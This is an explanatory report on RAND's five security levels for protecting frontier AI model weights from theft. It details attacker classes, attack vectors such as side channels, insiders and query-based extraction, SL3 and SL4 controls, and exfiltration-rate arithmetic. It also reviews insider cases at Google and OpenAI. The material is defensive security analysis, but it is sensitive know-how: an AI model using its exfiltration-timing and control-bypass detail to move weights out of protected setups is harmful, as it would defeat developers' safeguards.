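# Security levels for frontier AI model weights: what SL2 to SL5 require and how long each step takes

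## What the five security levels are and how they were set

Security levels are a five-step scale, SL1 to SL5, for how well an AI developer protects its model weights from theft. Each level is defined by the kind of attack a system should withstand, from an amateur's attempt at SL1 to a leading state's most determined operation at SL5. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) proposed the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for RAND, a non-profit US research organisation. They wanted AI companies and policymakers to mean the same thing when they call a model secure.

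### Why the scale is about weights

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they hold its abilities. RAND (2024) focuses on them because they are the product of the computing power, training data and research that make a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day) expensive to build. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief avoids the expense of building the model but still has to pay for the computing power to run it, which RAND put in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure it had before training, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

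Nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model's weights. A developer can suspend an account on its own service, but it cannot cut off access to a copy on someone else's hardware. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that users can run models with openly available weights on their own or rented machines, which limits anyone's capacity to monitor misuse. The same is true of stolen weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

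Model weights are easier to guard than other AI secrets partly because they are large. Frontier models take up terabytes, and copying one terabyte out over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours, which gives a security team time to notice. A model's architecture is small enough to send over a network in moments or for an engineer to memorize, and many more people need to know it to do their jobs. Research ideas are even harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports security experts' view that an idea as important as the attention mechanism behind today's language models could leak through a casual conversation at a party. Weights are also easier to guard because most people who work with them never need to read the file itself. A developer can give them a permitted interface, which is restricted software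 that lets them use the weights without being able to copy them freely.

### The attackers and the levels

RAND first sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels, each meant to defend against the class with the same number.

| Attacker class | Resources of one operation | What the attacker starts with | Matching security level |
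|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts, where they are untargeted or of moderate effort |
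| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with much less money and skill | Major attack infrastructure but no access; the insider has significant access | SL3: can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications | SL4: can likely thwart most of these operations |
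| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of these operations |

The classes describe operations, not organisations. The top cyber-capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable of those states prioritise most. The classes are points on a continuum, and each is defined to include the abilities of those below it. Unlike the other classes, OC3 combines attackers with little in common, such as a disgruntled researcher and a criminal gang. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

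Budgets rise a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 but only tenfold from OC3 to OC4. An OC4 operation's advantage comes mostly from things a criminal group cannot easily buy, such as the legal protection of a state, a tap on the communications network, and colleagues whose job is to recruit agents or break into buildings.

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. It describes SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" thwart their attackers, but SL5 only as a system that someone could plausibly argue would do so.

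### From interviews to scores

The team interviewed 32 experts. Six were national security officials who specialise in information security, and six were prominent figures in the security industry. Fourteen came from frontier AI companies, including eight senior security staff. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two were specialists in insider threats.

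The team used these interviews and the published literature to list 38 attack vectors, each a distinct way of getting closer to the weights. It included a vector if it found evidence of real-world use, if several experts testified to uses that are not public, or if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely.

The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. Four are ordinary computer security threats: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing that system, for instance through a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as querying a model enough to train an imitation of it. The other four are unusual routes into data and networks (such as wiretaps), physical access to buildings and devices, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion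 of people.

Experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector, on a scale from 1 to 5:

- 1: up to a 20 per cent chance of success
- 2: 20 to 40 per cent
- 3: 40 to 60 per cent
- 4: 60 to 80 per cent
- 5: more than 80 per cent

The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with only the protections that everyone has, roughly SL1. If an attack vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as a tamper-resistant chip, the score assumes that the company has that defence. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. Each score is for the most capable actor in the class and also reflects that actor's willingness to go ahead given the cost and the risk. For example, RAND considers a military takeover of a facility "not too difficult" for a state but scores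 it only 2 for OC5, presumably because of the retaliation that would follow.

The scores are less precise than a table of integers suggests. RAND gathered initial estimates, showed experts the tentative results for correction, and then held workshops where experts debated them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore describes the result as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. It set aside opinions that the record contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker cannot do something its members have repeatedly done.

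### The rule that places a measure on the ladder

RAND used these scores to assign each security measure to a level. A measure against a given attack vector belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector, meaning they would have a better than one-in-five chance of succeeding with it.

In a side-channel attack, for example, an attacker records the traces that electronic equipment gives off through its power use, radio emissions, sound or timing, and tries to work out the data inside. (TEMPEST is the name for both the study of such emissions and the standards for protecting against them.) Many experts doubt that anyone could extract a whole set of weights this way, because the channel carries too little information. But an attacker could instead target the key that decrypts the weights, which is tiny, and RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside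 a room with equipment costing $3,000.

Nevo and colleagues score side-channel attacks 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. Measures against these attacks start at SL4 because OC4 is the first with a score above 1. SL4 requires protection against the simplest of these attacks. Machines that hold weights may not share a room with untrusted devices, stand in view of a window or sit near a thin wall with an untrusted space on the other side. SL5, where the score is higher, adds countermeasures such as deliberate noise and time delays.

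That $3,000 figure seems inconsistent with a score of 1 for a criminal syndicate with a million dollars. The score probably covers the whole operation, which includes getting the equipment close to the right machine, knowing what to listen for, and accepting the risk of arrest. Still, side-channel attacks were among the vectors on which the experts disagreed most, and a slightly higher score for OC3 would have moved the first defences down to SL3.

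RAND used the rule as a guide when setting the five levels but did not derive them from it mechanically. Some measures do not counter any single attack vector, most notably the requirement for several independent layers of defence, so that one failure does not expose the weights. RAND chose these measures through repeated consultation with experts.

The threshold also leaves some risk, because a score of 1 can mean that a single operation against a single target has a nearly 20 per cent chance of success. RAND warns that many attempts raise the combined likelihood. If an attack has a 10 per cent chance of success and ten groups try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. A company that attracts a steady stream of OC3 attackers should therefore not ignore a vector just because it scores 1.

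### Why the step after SL3 is a large one

RAND reports that eight of the vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and likely feasible for OC4 or OC5, but its table of scores contains nine. Eight of these become likely feasible at OC4, and the ninth, military takeover, only at OC5.

| Attacker class | Vectors that first score above 1 at this class | Vectors that score 4 or 5 for this class |
|---|---|---|
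| OC1 | 10 | 0 |
| OC2 | 5 | 2 |
| OC3 | 14 | 13 |
| OC4 | 8 | 18 |
| OC5 | 1 | 29 |

The step to OC4 adds eight new methods, fewer than the step to OC3, but few of the eight can be countered with a software update or a stricter password policy. Four involve the building or the equipment inside it: side-channel attacks, defeating cameras and electronic locks, opening up protected hardware, and armed break-in. Two work through people and the organisation, by placing an agent among the job candidates or by using leverage over the company. The other two are planting backdoors in the algorithms or products that control access, and extracting weights through large numbers of queries to the model.

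A developer that has prepared only for criminals and insiders has had little reason to work on any of the eight. RAND suspects that many companies are not considering them at all, and notes that even some senior security experts either do not know about certain tools that states have or assume those tools cannot work.

Familiar methods also become more dangerous between OC3 and OC4. The score for direct access to a large stock of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, rises from 2 to 4, as does the score for eavesdropping and wiretaps. The score for less secure copies of the weights rises from 3 to 5, which means that a state operation will very probably find and use any copy the company has lost track of.

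### Levels, benchmarks and environments

A security level names an outcome, such as "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates", while its benchmark lists the minimum measures that RAND and its experts believe a system needs to reach that outcome. Irregular, the security company that co-author Dan Lahav heads, calls the benchmarks "preliminary" in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, and says that they "roughly" achieve each level. RAND calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

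A company that claims to be "at SL3" may mean that it has put the listed measures in place, which an auditor could check, or that a criminal syndicate would fail to steal its weights, which a checklist cannot prove. One overlooked copy of the weights can leave them open to theft even if the company has implemented everything else on the list. A company may also achieve the intended protection with measures that differ from RAND's list. RAND suggests using the benchmarks to identify developers that consistently fall short, as opposed to those that have solved the same problem in a slightly different way.

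RAND chose fixed security levels because the theft of a dangerous model would harm people outside the company, and because AI companies had begun to promise in their voluntary safety policies that security would be proportionate to a model's risk, without specifying the measures needed. General cybersecurity frameworks have in recent years moved away from fixed levels and towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. RAND accepts that this works well when a company mainly risks its own money.

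The benchmarks are cumulative, so each one from SL2 up requires every control from the levels below it. Strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, because an attacker needs only one way in. For example, excellent software security does not stop an attacker from bribing an employee.

RAND also had five settings in mind in which a developer has to protect weights:

- training, while the model is still learning
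- research on trained large models, such as fine-tuning them
- internal deployment, where the developer's own staff use the model
- public API deployment, where customers send requests to the model over the internet
- on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model independently

A developer can in principle cut a research copy off from the outside world, but a commercial service has to stay online, which limits how far the developer can isolate its weights. A company's claim to meet a security level therefore means little unless the company says which of these settings the claim covers.

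RAND does not use the scale to decide which level a given model needs, but leaves that to a separate judgement about what the model can do, what harm it could cause and whether others can already get similar abilities elsewhere.

### How far to trust the scale

The lower security levels are better supported than the higher ones because experts agreed more about them. They largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 can do and about the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about details at SL3 and about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the SL3 benchmark would already stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Experts also agreed more on which measures belong in a benchmark than on which of them contribute most to security. A developer with a limited budget would most want to know which measures contribute most, but experts'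 answers were least consistent at the higher levels.

Some of this disagreement comes from secrecy. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an estimate based on detected attacks will be too low. RAND's analysis also mostly assumes a foreign state that steals in secret. A company would have a much harder time than the scores imply if its own government were willing to use its domestic powers against it.

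The scores also describe what was feasible in 2024. RAND marked seven vectors that it thought could change very rapidly, including social engineering, password cracking and all five of the AI-specific attacks. Any tool that makes a method easier, including an AI tool, could put a weaker class of attacker over the threshold, so that the matching defence would be needed at a lower security level. The definitions of the levels would stay the same, because they refer to attackers and not to techniques, but the benchmarks would need revision, as RAND expected.

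The scale covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It does not address sabotage, such as poisoning the training data or tampering with a model so that it misbehaves, except where tampering helps a thief. It also leaves out the misuse of a model through its normal interface and the theft of source code, training data and research ideas. RAND has since extended the approach to research ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. These build on the weight levels, so a developer must first secure the underlying models to a suitable SL and then add further measures to protect an insight.

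## From SL2 to SL3: protecting weights from insiders and organised criminals

SL3 adds criminal syndicates and the company's own employees to the SL2 threat model. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, and its experts generally agreed that defending against them deserves significant effort.

### The SL2 starting point

An SL2 developer keeps its weights only on servers, never on laptops or other local devices. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The servers encrypt the weights, and a key management system stores the encryption keys and controls their use, so a thief who takes only a disk cannot use the weights on it.

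RAND applies its strictest SL2 rules to what it calls sensitive interactions: direct access to the weights, access to code that can reach them, and work on any code or settings that affect the system's security. Staff can do these things only from the internal network or through an encrypted connection to it. They must also confirm their identity with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so that a stolen password alone is not enough. They do this for every interaction, or whenever a short period such as 60 seconds has passed since the last check. The system logs each interaction in a record that nobody can edit.

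An accredited outside firm must review the system and try to break into it before the developer may consider it secure. The developer also pays outsiders who report flaws, sends its staff fake phishing emails, and keeps a qualified response team on call at all hours. RAND describes most of SL2 as ordinary good practice, applied everywhere so that no blind spots remain.

A dishonest employee could still get around SL2 easily. SL2 allows the whole relevant development team to have access to the weights. Researchers may also copy the weights to another server, as long as the copy meets the same rules, and the company can search its network regularly for improper copies instead of blocking them. SL2 therefore gives a company a good record of who accessed the weights, but does little to stop someone on the team from taking them.

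### Using the weights without being able to copy them

At SL3 the developer keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations. The machines there do not run less secure software, and no other organisation uses them. A developer that rents cloud servers needs a network reserved for sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud. Employees can no longer make their own copies of the weights.

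The biggest change for staff is that even authorised users can no longer read the weights freely over the ordinary network and must work through permitted interfaces instead. RAND describes three designs, and at least one of them, or another that the security team has approved, must protect every copy of the weights.

One design gives staff a fixed set of functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For ordinary use, the function takes in text and returns text. For fine-tuning, one function runs the model forwards on an input and returns its final layer's results, and a second takes an error signal at that layer and works backwards to the matching signal at the input. Researchers can train with these signals without receiving the weights.

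Certifying a function requires checking whether its outputs could reveal the weights, as well as whether it copies the file. If a function returns one weight per call, someone could call it repeatedly until they had the whole model. RAND gives a subtler example, in which an engineer can choose any loss function (the formula that scores how wrong a model's output is). The engineer could choose formulas whose scores depend on particular weights, then work out the weights from the scores.

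Another design lets researchers run any code next to the weights but limits how much data can leave. RAND suggests a limit of less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. One of its examples is a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. Copying a terabyte at that rate would take almost three centuries.

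RAND's other example exceeds RAND's own limit for a one-terabyte model. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. If everyone used the full quota, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, or 60 per cent of the model.

A thief might not need the whole file either. Models can still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, and in models built from many partly separate "experts", a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file. Then one researcher with a one-gigabyte quota would need about eight years to take the useful 100 gigabytes, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need only two months.

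The third design is for work that needs complete freedom. Engineers use a computer or network with no outside connection and no working USB ports or Bluetooth, in a room where guards keep out phones and storage devices. They can read the weights there, but can take out only what they remember or write down. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, though it costs more and is hard to scale to many people.

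### Fewer people, and nobody acting alone

SL3 replaces the development team's open-ended access with fixed limits. RAND allows up to 100 people to run arbitrary code with limited output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Staff must renew their permissions periodically, and no outside service has access to the weights.

At least two people must approve any update to sensitive code, including the code of the permitted interfaces. RAND stresses that the software must not let anyone bypass this approval, for example with a "force submit" button or by editing the files directly. Security staff must also review sensitive actions before they take effect, which RAND admits may cause a significant delay. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy of the weights, for instance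 when setting up a new data centre.

These rules also help against criminals. A hacker who takes over an engineer's laptop can do whatever that engineer could do alone, so limiting what one employee can do limits the hacker too. An attacker who controls several laptops could still propose a change from one and approve it from another overnight. RAND requires a waiting period to counter this, but only from SL4.

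Under an insider-threat programme, the company checks the background of every employee and screens those with access to the weights again every six months. It also trains staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that, in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. RAND also suggests telling staff that the company monitors their use of the weights and will prosecute tampering, and asking them to sign a statement about it.

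### Monitoring, testing and a second layer of defence

SL3 adds a requirement to review the log that SL2 requires. Security staff read samples of the traffic to and from the weights, and software searches for anomalies such as a jump in the amount of data, an unusually long connection, or large outputs that no human could read. The software adds up each user's activity over many sessions and compares activity across users, because a careful thief could split a theft into small pieces.

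The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, warns in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* that monitoring methods that work in ordinary corporate networks may be infeasible at the volume of data AI systems move. Permitted interfaces should make monitoring easier, since the company can concentrate on the few routes that lead out from the weights.

The developer also keeps a "gold image", a read-only master copy of all the software that protects the weights, and frequently compares the software in use against it. A difference could mean that an intruder has changed something, or that an administrator made a mistake. RAND wants the developer to correct both, because an accidental change can weaken security as much as a deliberate one.

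A honeypot is a decoy meant to attract thieves. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has any reason to use, so that anyone who opens it sets off an alarm. Most employees should not know which decoys exist. RAND reports that many experts think honeypots are ineffective, which makes them one of the weaker items on the list.

Testing at SL3 is much more realistic than at SL2. The developer hires an elite outside team with substantial funding, often including people who have worked in leading offensive security groups. The testers get the system's design, its source code and an employee's login details so that they can simulate an insider attack. They can also ask for any other access that would let them test a different part of the system.

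SL3 also shortens the deadlines for software updates. Companies must install critical security updates on staff devices within two days, down from seven at SL2, and on production systems within seven days, down from 21. Criminals often attack companies that have been slow to install a fix, so updating sooner reduces their chances of success.

Fast updates do not help against a flaw that nobody has reported, so SL3 also requires two independent security layers. RAND counts a layer as independent if the developer believes it would hold even after an attacker completely defeated every other layer. Two locks that open with the same administrator's password would therefore count as one layer. Testers attack each layer separately, and if either fails, the developer has to treat the whole system as having failed.

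### An employee tries to copy the weights

Suppose a researcher who helps train a model decides to take its weights to a competitor. The researcher has a working account, a hardware security key and a legitimate reason to use the model.

| Stage | What happens at SL2 | What happens at SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing in | The system accepts the hardware key and logs the visit | The same, but only if the researcher is on a short list and has renewed the permission |
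| Opening the weights | The researcher can read them, and the log records it | The researcher can use the model only through a permitted interface |
| Changing the code that controls access | The log records the change, but nobody else has to approve it | A second person and a security reviewer have to approve it, and the gold image exposes a change that bypassed them |
| Making another copy inside the company | The company either blocks improper copies or searches for them later | The researcher cannot make one without approval from several people, including an executive |
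| Sending the data out | General network security tools may notice, but no rule limits the amount | The interface restricts what can leave, and anomaly detection looks for unusual transfers |
| Afterwards | Investigators can use the log to work out who did it | Investigators have the log, the alerts and the record of each approval |

At SL2, the researcher could finish the theft before anyone reads the log. Copying the file may take most of a day, but the benchmark does not require anyone to be watching while it happens. The log is most useful afterwards, for identifying the thief.

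At SL3 the same researcher fails at the second stage and has to find a way around the interface. Each workaround needs another person's approval or leaves signs that other people are looking for. The main remaining risk is cooperation, for example between two engineers who approve each other's changes and a security reviewer who does not look closely. A flaw in the interface could also let the researcher through, so RAND wants a second layer that does not depend on the interface.

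### Why a running company can make the change

Most of these measures are changes to software, rules or staffing, such as writing a restricted interface, removing people from an access list or hiring outside testers. They do not require a new building or a new kind of chip, so they are largely late-bindable controls, which a company can add to an existing system shortly before it needs them.

A few measures take longer to arrange. Every path from a public space to the servers must pass through at least two locked entrances or guarded checkpoints, controlled by the developer or a high-end security firm, not the building's owner. A company that shares cloud machines with other customers has to move its weights to dedicated ones. These changes involve contracts and some building work, but an ordinary data centre can accommodate them.

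Hiring could be slower. RAND asks for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger, so a company of 3,000 would need 150. At least one member must have hands-on experience with attacks by capable states. A large company could need more security staff under this SL3 formula than the figure of about 100 that RAND gives for SL4.

Much of the burden of SL3 falls on researchers. RAND notes that many existing ways of working break the SL3 rules because they give full access to the weights. Examples include using popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. The company has to rebuild such tools around a permitted interface, move the work to an isolated room, or give it up. A researcher who used to load a model on any convenient server to try out an idea would now have to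 request access, wait for a review and keep track of an output quota. RAND warns that people could use up a quota by accident, and that developers may need new tools that send less data.

The experts disagreed about how much of this inconvenience is worthwhile. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces ease this trade-off, because someone who can do a job through a restricted function does not need direct access. The interfaces are therefore the best place to start. A company can tighten an access list in an afternoon, but if its researchers still depend on tools that read the weights directly, it will have to stop their work or grant exceptions.

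### Insider theft at AI companies so far

The best documented insider case concerns Google's computing infrastructure, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account for about a year from May 2022. Business Today reports in *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* that prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

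Ding didn't need to hack anything. Prosecutors said that he copied text from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them (The Hacker News, 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup*). Google found out only in late 2023, months after the uploads had ended, when it learned that he had presented publicly in China to potential investors in his own start-up.

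Ding's colleagues might have noticed something earlier. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that he hid his links to two Chinese technology companies from Google, and that while he was in China, an intern used his identification card several times to make it look as though he was in the office. A reporting programme like the one RAND recommends is meant to catch such behaviour, but it works only if whoever sees the behaviour understands that it matters.

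A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. He is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

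The sentence was heavier than the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. It is still light given the possible value of the material. Warning staff about prosecution, as RAND advises, may deter someone with a career to protect, but would probably do less to deter someone who expects to be rich and abroad before the company notices.

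Ding's lawyer argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of employees had access to them. The trade-secret convictions stood, but such broad access is a real weakness, because one more person opening a file does not look unusual. Short access lists make theft harder and unusual access easier to spot.

A more recent case is still in court, and the defendant has not been convicted. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged a former engineer on OpenAI's product team with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He allegedly put it inside toilet paper behind a television to capture confidential conversations about the company's technology (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). A court ordered him to stay in custody after prosecutors argued that he had considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI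 Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*). A court filing shows that he had a one-way ticket out of the United States (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*).

A permitted interface would not have stopped Ding's uploads or the recording that prosecutors allege, because neither man needed access to the weights. SL3 includes thorough searches for unauthorised devices, for example every month, but RAND lists them among the protections for places that hold weights, which may not include a conference room. Protecting research ideas requires the separate measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose.

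Insiders may have stolen weights without appearing in these cases, because court records include only people who were caught and whose employers involved the authorities. Google discovered Ding's theft through a public talk, and a thief who kept quiet might never have appeared in the record.

### RAND's SL3 standard

RAND has since returned to SL3. The agenda that NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published for an online workshop in July 2026 lists a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre called "RAND SL3 Standard". As of mid-October 2026, RAND does not appear to have published the standard, so outsiders cannot yet compare its requirements with the 2024 benchmark.

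The benchmark leaves open several questions that a standard would probably have to answer before an auditor could certify a company against it. Each security team decides for itself which interfaces are strong enough. Most of the output limits are only examples, and some of them conflict. The benchmark does not explain how to prove that two layers are independent. It draws on existing US rules for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information, but does not require a formal assessment.

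NIST is also developing standards for secure AI data centres, and it held the workshop as part of that effort (*Securing AI Data Center*). In the same month it released the first public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says the draft analyses threats and security gaps and proposes basic recommendations.

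The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff that developers must plan for years ahead. An SL3 standard would have less reason to start there, since most of the 2024 benchmark consists of software and procedures. But a developer about to sign a long contract for cloud servers would want to know early what the standard will require for dedicated machines and guarded entrances.

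## From SL3 to SL4: isolating the weights and limiting how fast data can leave

SL4 is the first level meant to stop state attackers. It has to withstand what RAND calls OC4 attackers, which include many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored hacking groups. To reach SL4, the developer keeps everything it built for SL3, moves the weights to physically separate machines, and uses hardware to limit how much data can leave those machines.

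### What changes when the attacker is a state

The top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. For a sense of scale, RAND notes that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and that the FBI director implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. A frontier AI company could therefore face several operations at once, and the weights would be stolen if any one of them succeeded.

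A state also gets more for its money than a criminal group would, because it can reuse attack tools it already owns at little extra cost. It may therefore spend much less than the full price of breaking into a system, which analysts often use to judge the system's security. For example, buying or developing a way to run code through the Chrome browser might cost $500,000. A developer at SL4 has to expect several of its defences to fail, so the number of independent security layers rises from two to four.

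Most state intruders go undetected for years, according to RAND, so even a slow leak can add up to the theft of all the weights.

### Separating the machines that hold the weights

RAND calls the isolated equipment a "protected setup". It can be a single device or a whole data centre, and a developer can have several, each with its own copy of the weights. The machines inside do no other work. Every connection to the outside, including to the developer's own offices, has a defined purpose.

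The developer has to choose where to draw the boundary around the weights. A boundary around one server leaves little to guard, but everything that server exchanges with other servers has to cross it. Training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so in practice the boundary has to surround the whole cluster, which includes many more machines and the people who maintain them.

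Isolating the weights is harder on rented hardware. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet the SL4 requirements, although a more tailored service might. At a minimum, the developer's hardware must be in a separate room. A company that met SL3 with dedicated machines in a shared hall would have to move them or build walls around them.

Inside the protected setup, staff remove or disable every means of communication that the permitted interfaces do not need. They take out cameras, speakers, Wi-Fi modules and antennae, and can fill USB ports with epoxy. Nobody may bring a phone, laptop or memory stick into or near the setup. Guards and electronic systems watch every entrance at all times, so that even two people working together cannot enter without someone else's approval. Each visit goes into a paper logbook and an electronic record.

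Once suitable chips are available, SL4 also includes confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted or isolated from the host machine while a chip is using them.

### Hardware at the boundary

At SL3, a permitted interface can be a program on an ordinary server. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so every interface between the weights and the outside world must pass through specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. This could be an FPGA (a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture) or an ASIC (a chip made for a single job). It accepts only simple requests to run the model or, if necessary, to train it.

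An intruder who takes over an ordinary server can install a program that copies the weights. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) that accepts only a few kinds of request gives the intruder far fewer functions to exploit. But a new product feature could require a new circuit design, so RAND suggests ASICs only for especially stable interfaces.

Hardware also protects the logs. The protected setup can send them through a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, to a separate network with no other connections. Intruders who control the servers may be able to send false entries, but they cannot erase the true ones already sent.

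Software then compares the logs with a short list of well-understood activities and raises an alert about anything else. This is stricter than the anomaly detection at SL3, because staff have to explain every unfamiliar activity, then either add it to the list or treat it as a breach. RAND accepts that a company may be able to do this only for its most important systems.

All hardware must also pass a source-code audit, in which reviewers examine the code built into each device. RAND describes network cards and GPUs as a particularly large gap, which is a serious problem for AI developers because their data centres consist largely of GPUs and the network equipment connecting them. The manufacturer usually owns the code, so the developer cannot close the gap alone.

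Machines with access to the weights may run only applications on an approved list. RAND expects popular machine learning platforms to fail the review because they depend on so many other pieces of software. The developer would have to spend heavily on securing them or build its own.

### Slower changes and constant testing

Unlike SL3, SL4 requires a wait of at least 24 hours after someone proposes a change to the weight interface's code before it takes effect. This gives other staff a working day to notice and block a malicious change.

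The developer also tests the isolation from the inside to find routes that a thief could use. One method, which some specialists call blue-dye testing, is to run a program inside the protected setup that continually tries to copy itself and contact an internet address. A human team also starts from the server that holds the weights and looks for less obvious ways out.

RAND suggests a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience of capable state attackers. The team should be able to find important zero-days itself. It should also be able to veto network, product and workplace decisions that could weaken security, even commercially important ones. RAND calls this power "unreasonable" (the quotation marks are RAND's) to make clear that other departments will resent it.

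### How long a theft takes at a given speed

An output-rate limit caps how much data can leave the protected setup in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they use.

At SL3, a cap on how fast data can leave is one of several ways to build a permitted interface. At SL4, the cap must apply to the combined traffic of all network connections out of the protected setup. It must also be built into the hardware, for instance by using cables that can carry only a limited amount of data. An intruder with an administrator's password could change a software setting, but someone would have to enter the building to replace a cable.

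The time needed to copy a model follows from a simple formula:

time in seconds = size in bits ÷ rate in bits per second

A hypothetical 2-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits. Copying it would take about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

RAND gives 5 per cent of the weights' total size per year as an example of a suitable SL4 limit. For this model that is 100 gigabytes a year, an average of about 25 kilobits per second. The table also shows how long it would take to copy the useful part, which RAND estimates is a tenth of the file or less. All the figures are illustrative.

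| Outbound rate | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy the useful 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 32 megabits per second | 5.8 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 18.5 days |
| 25 kilobits per second (5 per cent a year) | 20 years | 2 years |

A limit that allows a theft in 185 days gives little protection against an intruder who can stay hidden for years. Even the 5 per cent limit may be too high, since it would let an intruder take half of the useful part in a year. Setting the limit at 5 per cent of the useful part instead would allow 10 gigabytes a year, or about 2.5 kilobits per second. RAND says more research is needed to set the limit accurately.

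### The problem of a busy public service

A public service has to send its answers to customers. If it produces a million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, it sends 4 million bytes (32 megabits) every second, enough to carry 2 terabytes in about 5.8 days. These figures are also illustrative, but at that rate the service's ordinary traffic is more than 1,200 times what the 5 per cent limit would allow.

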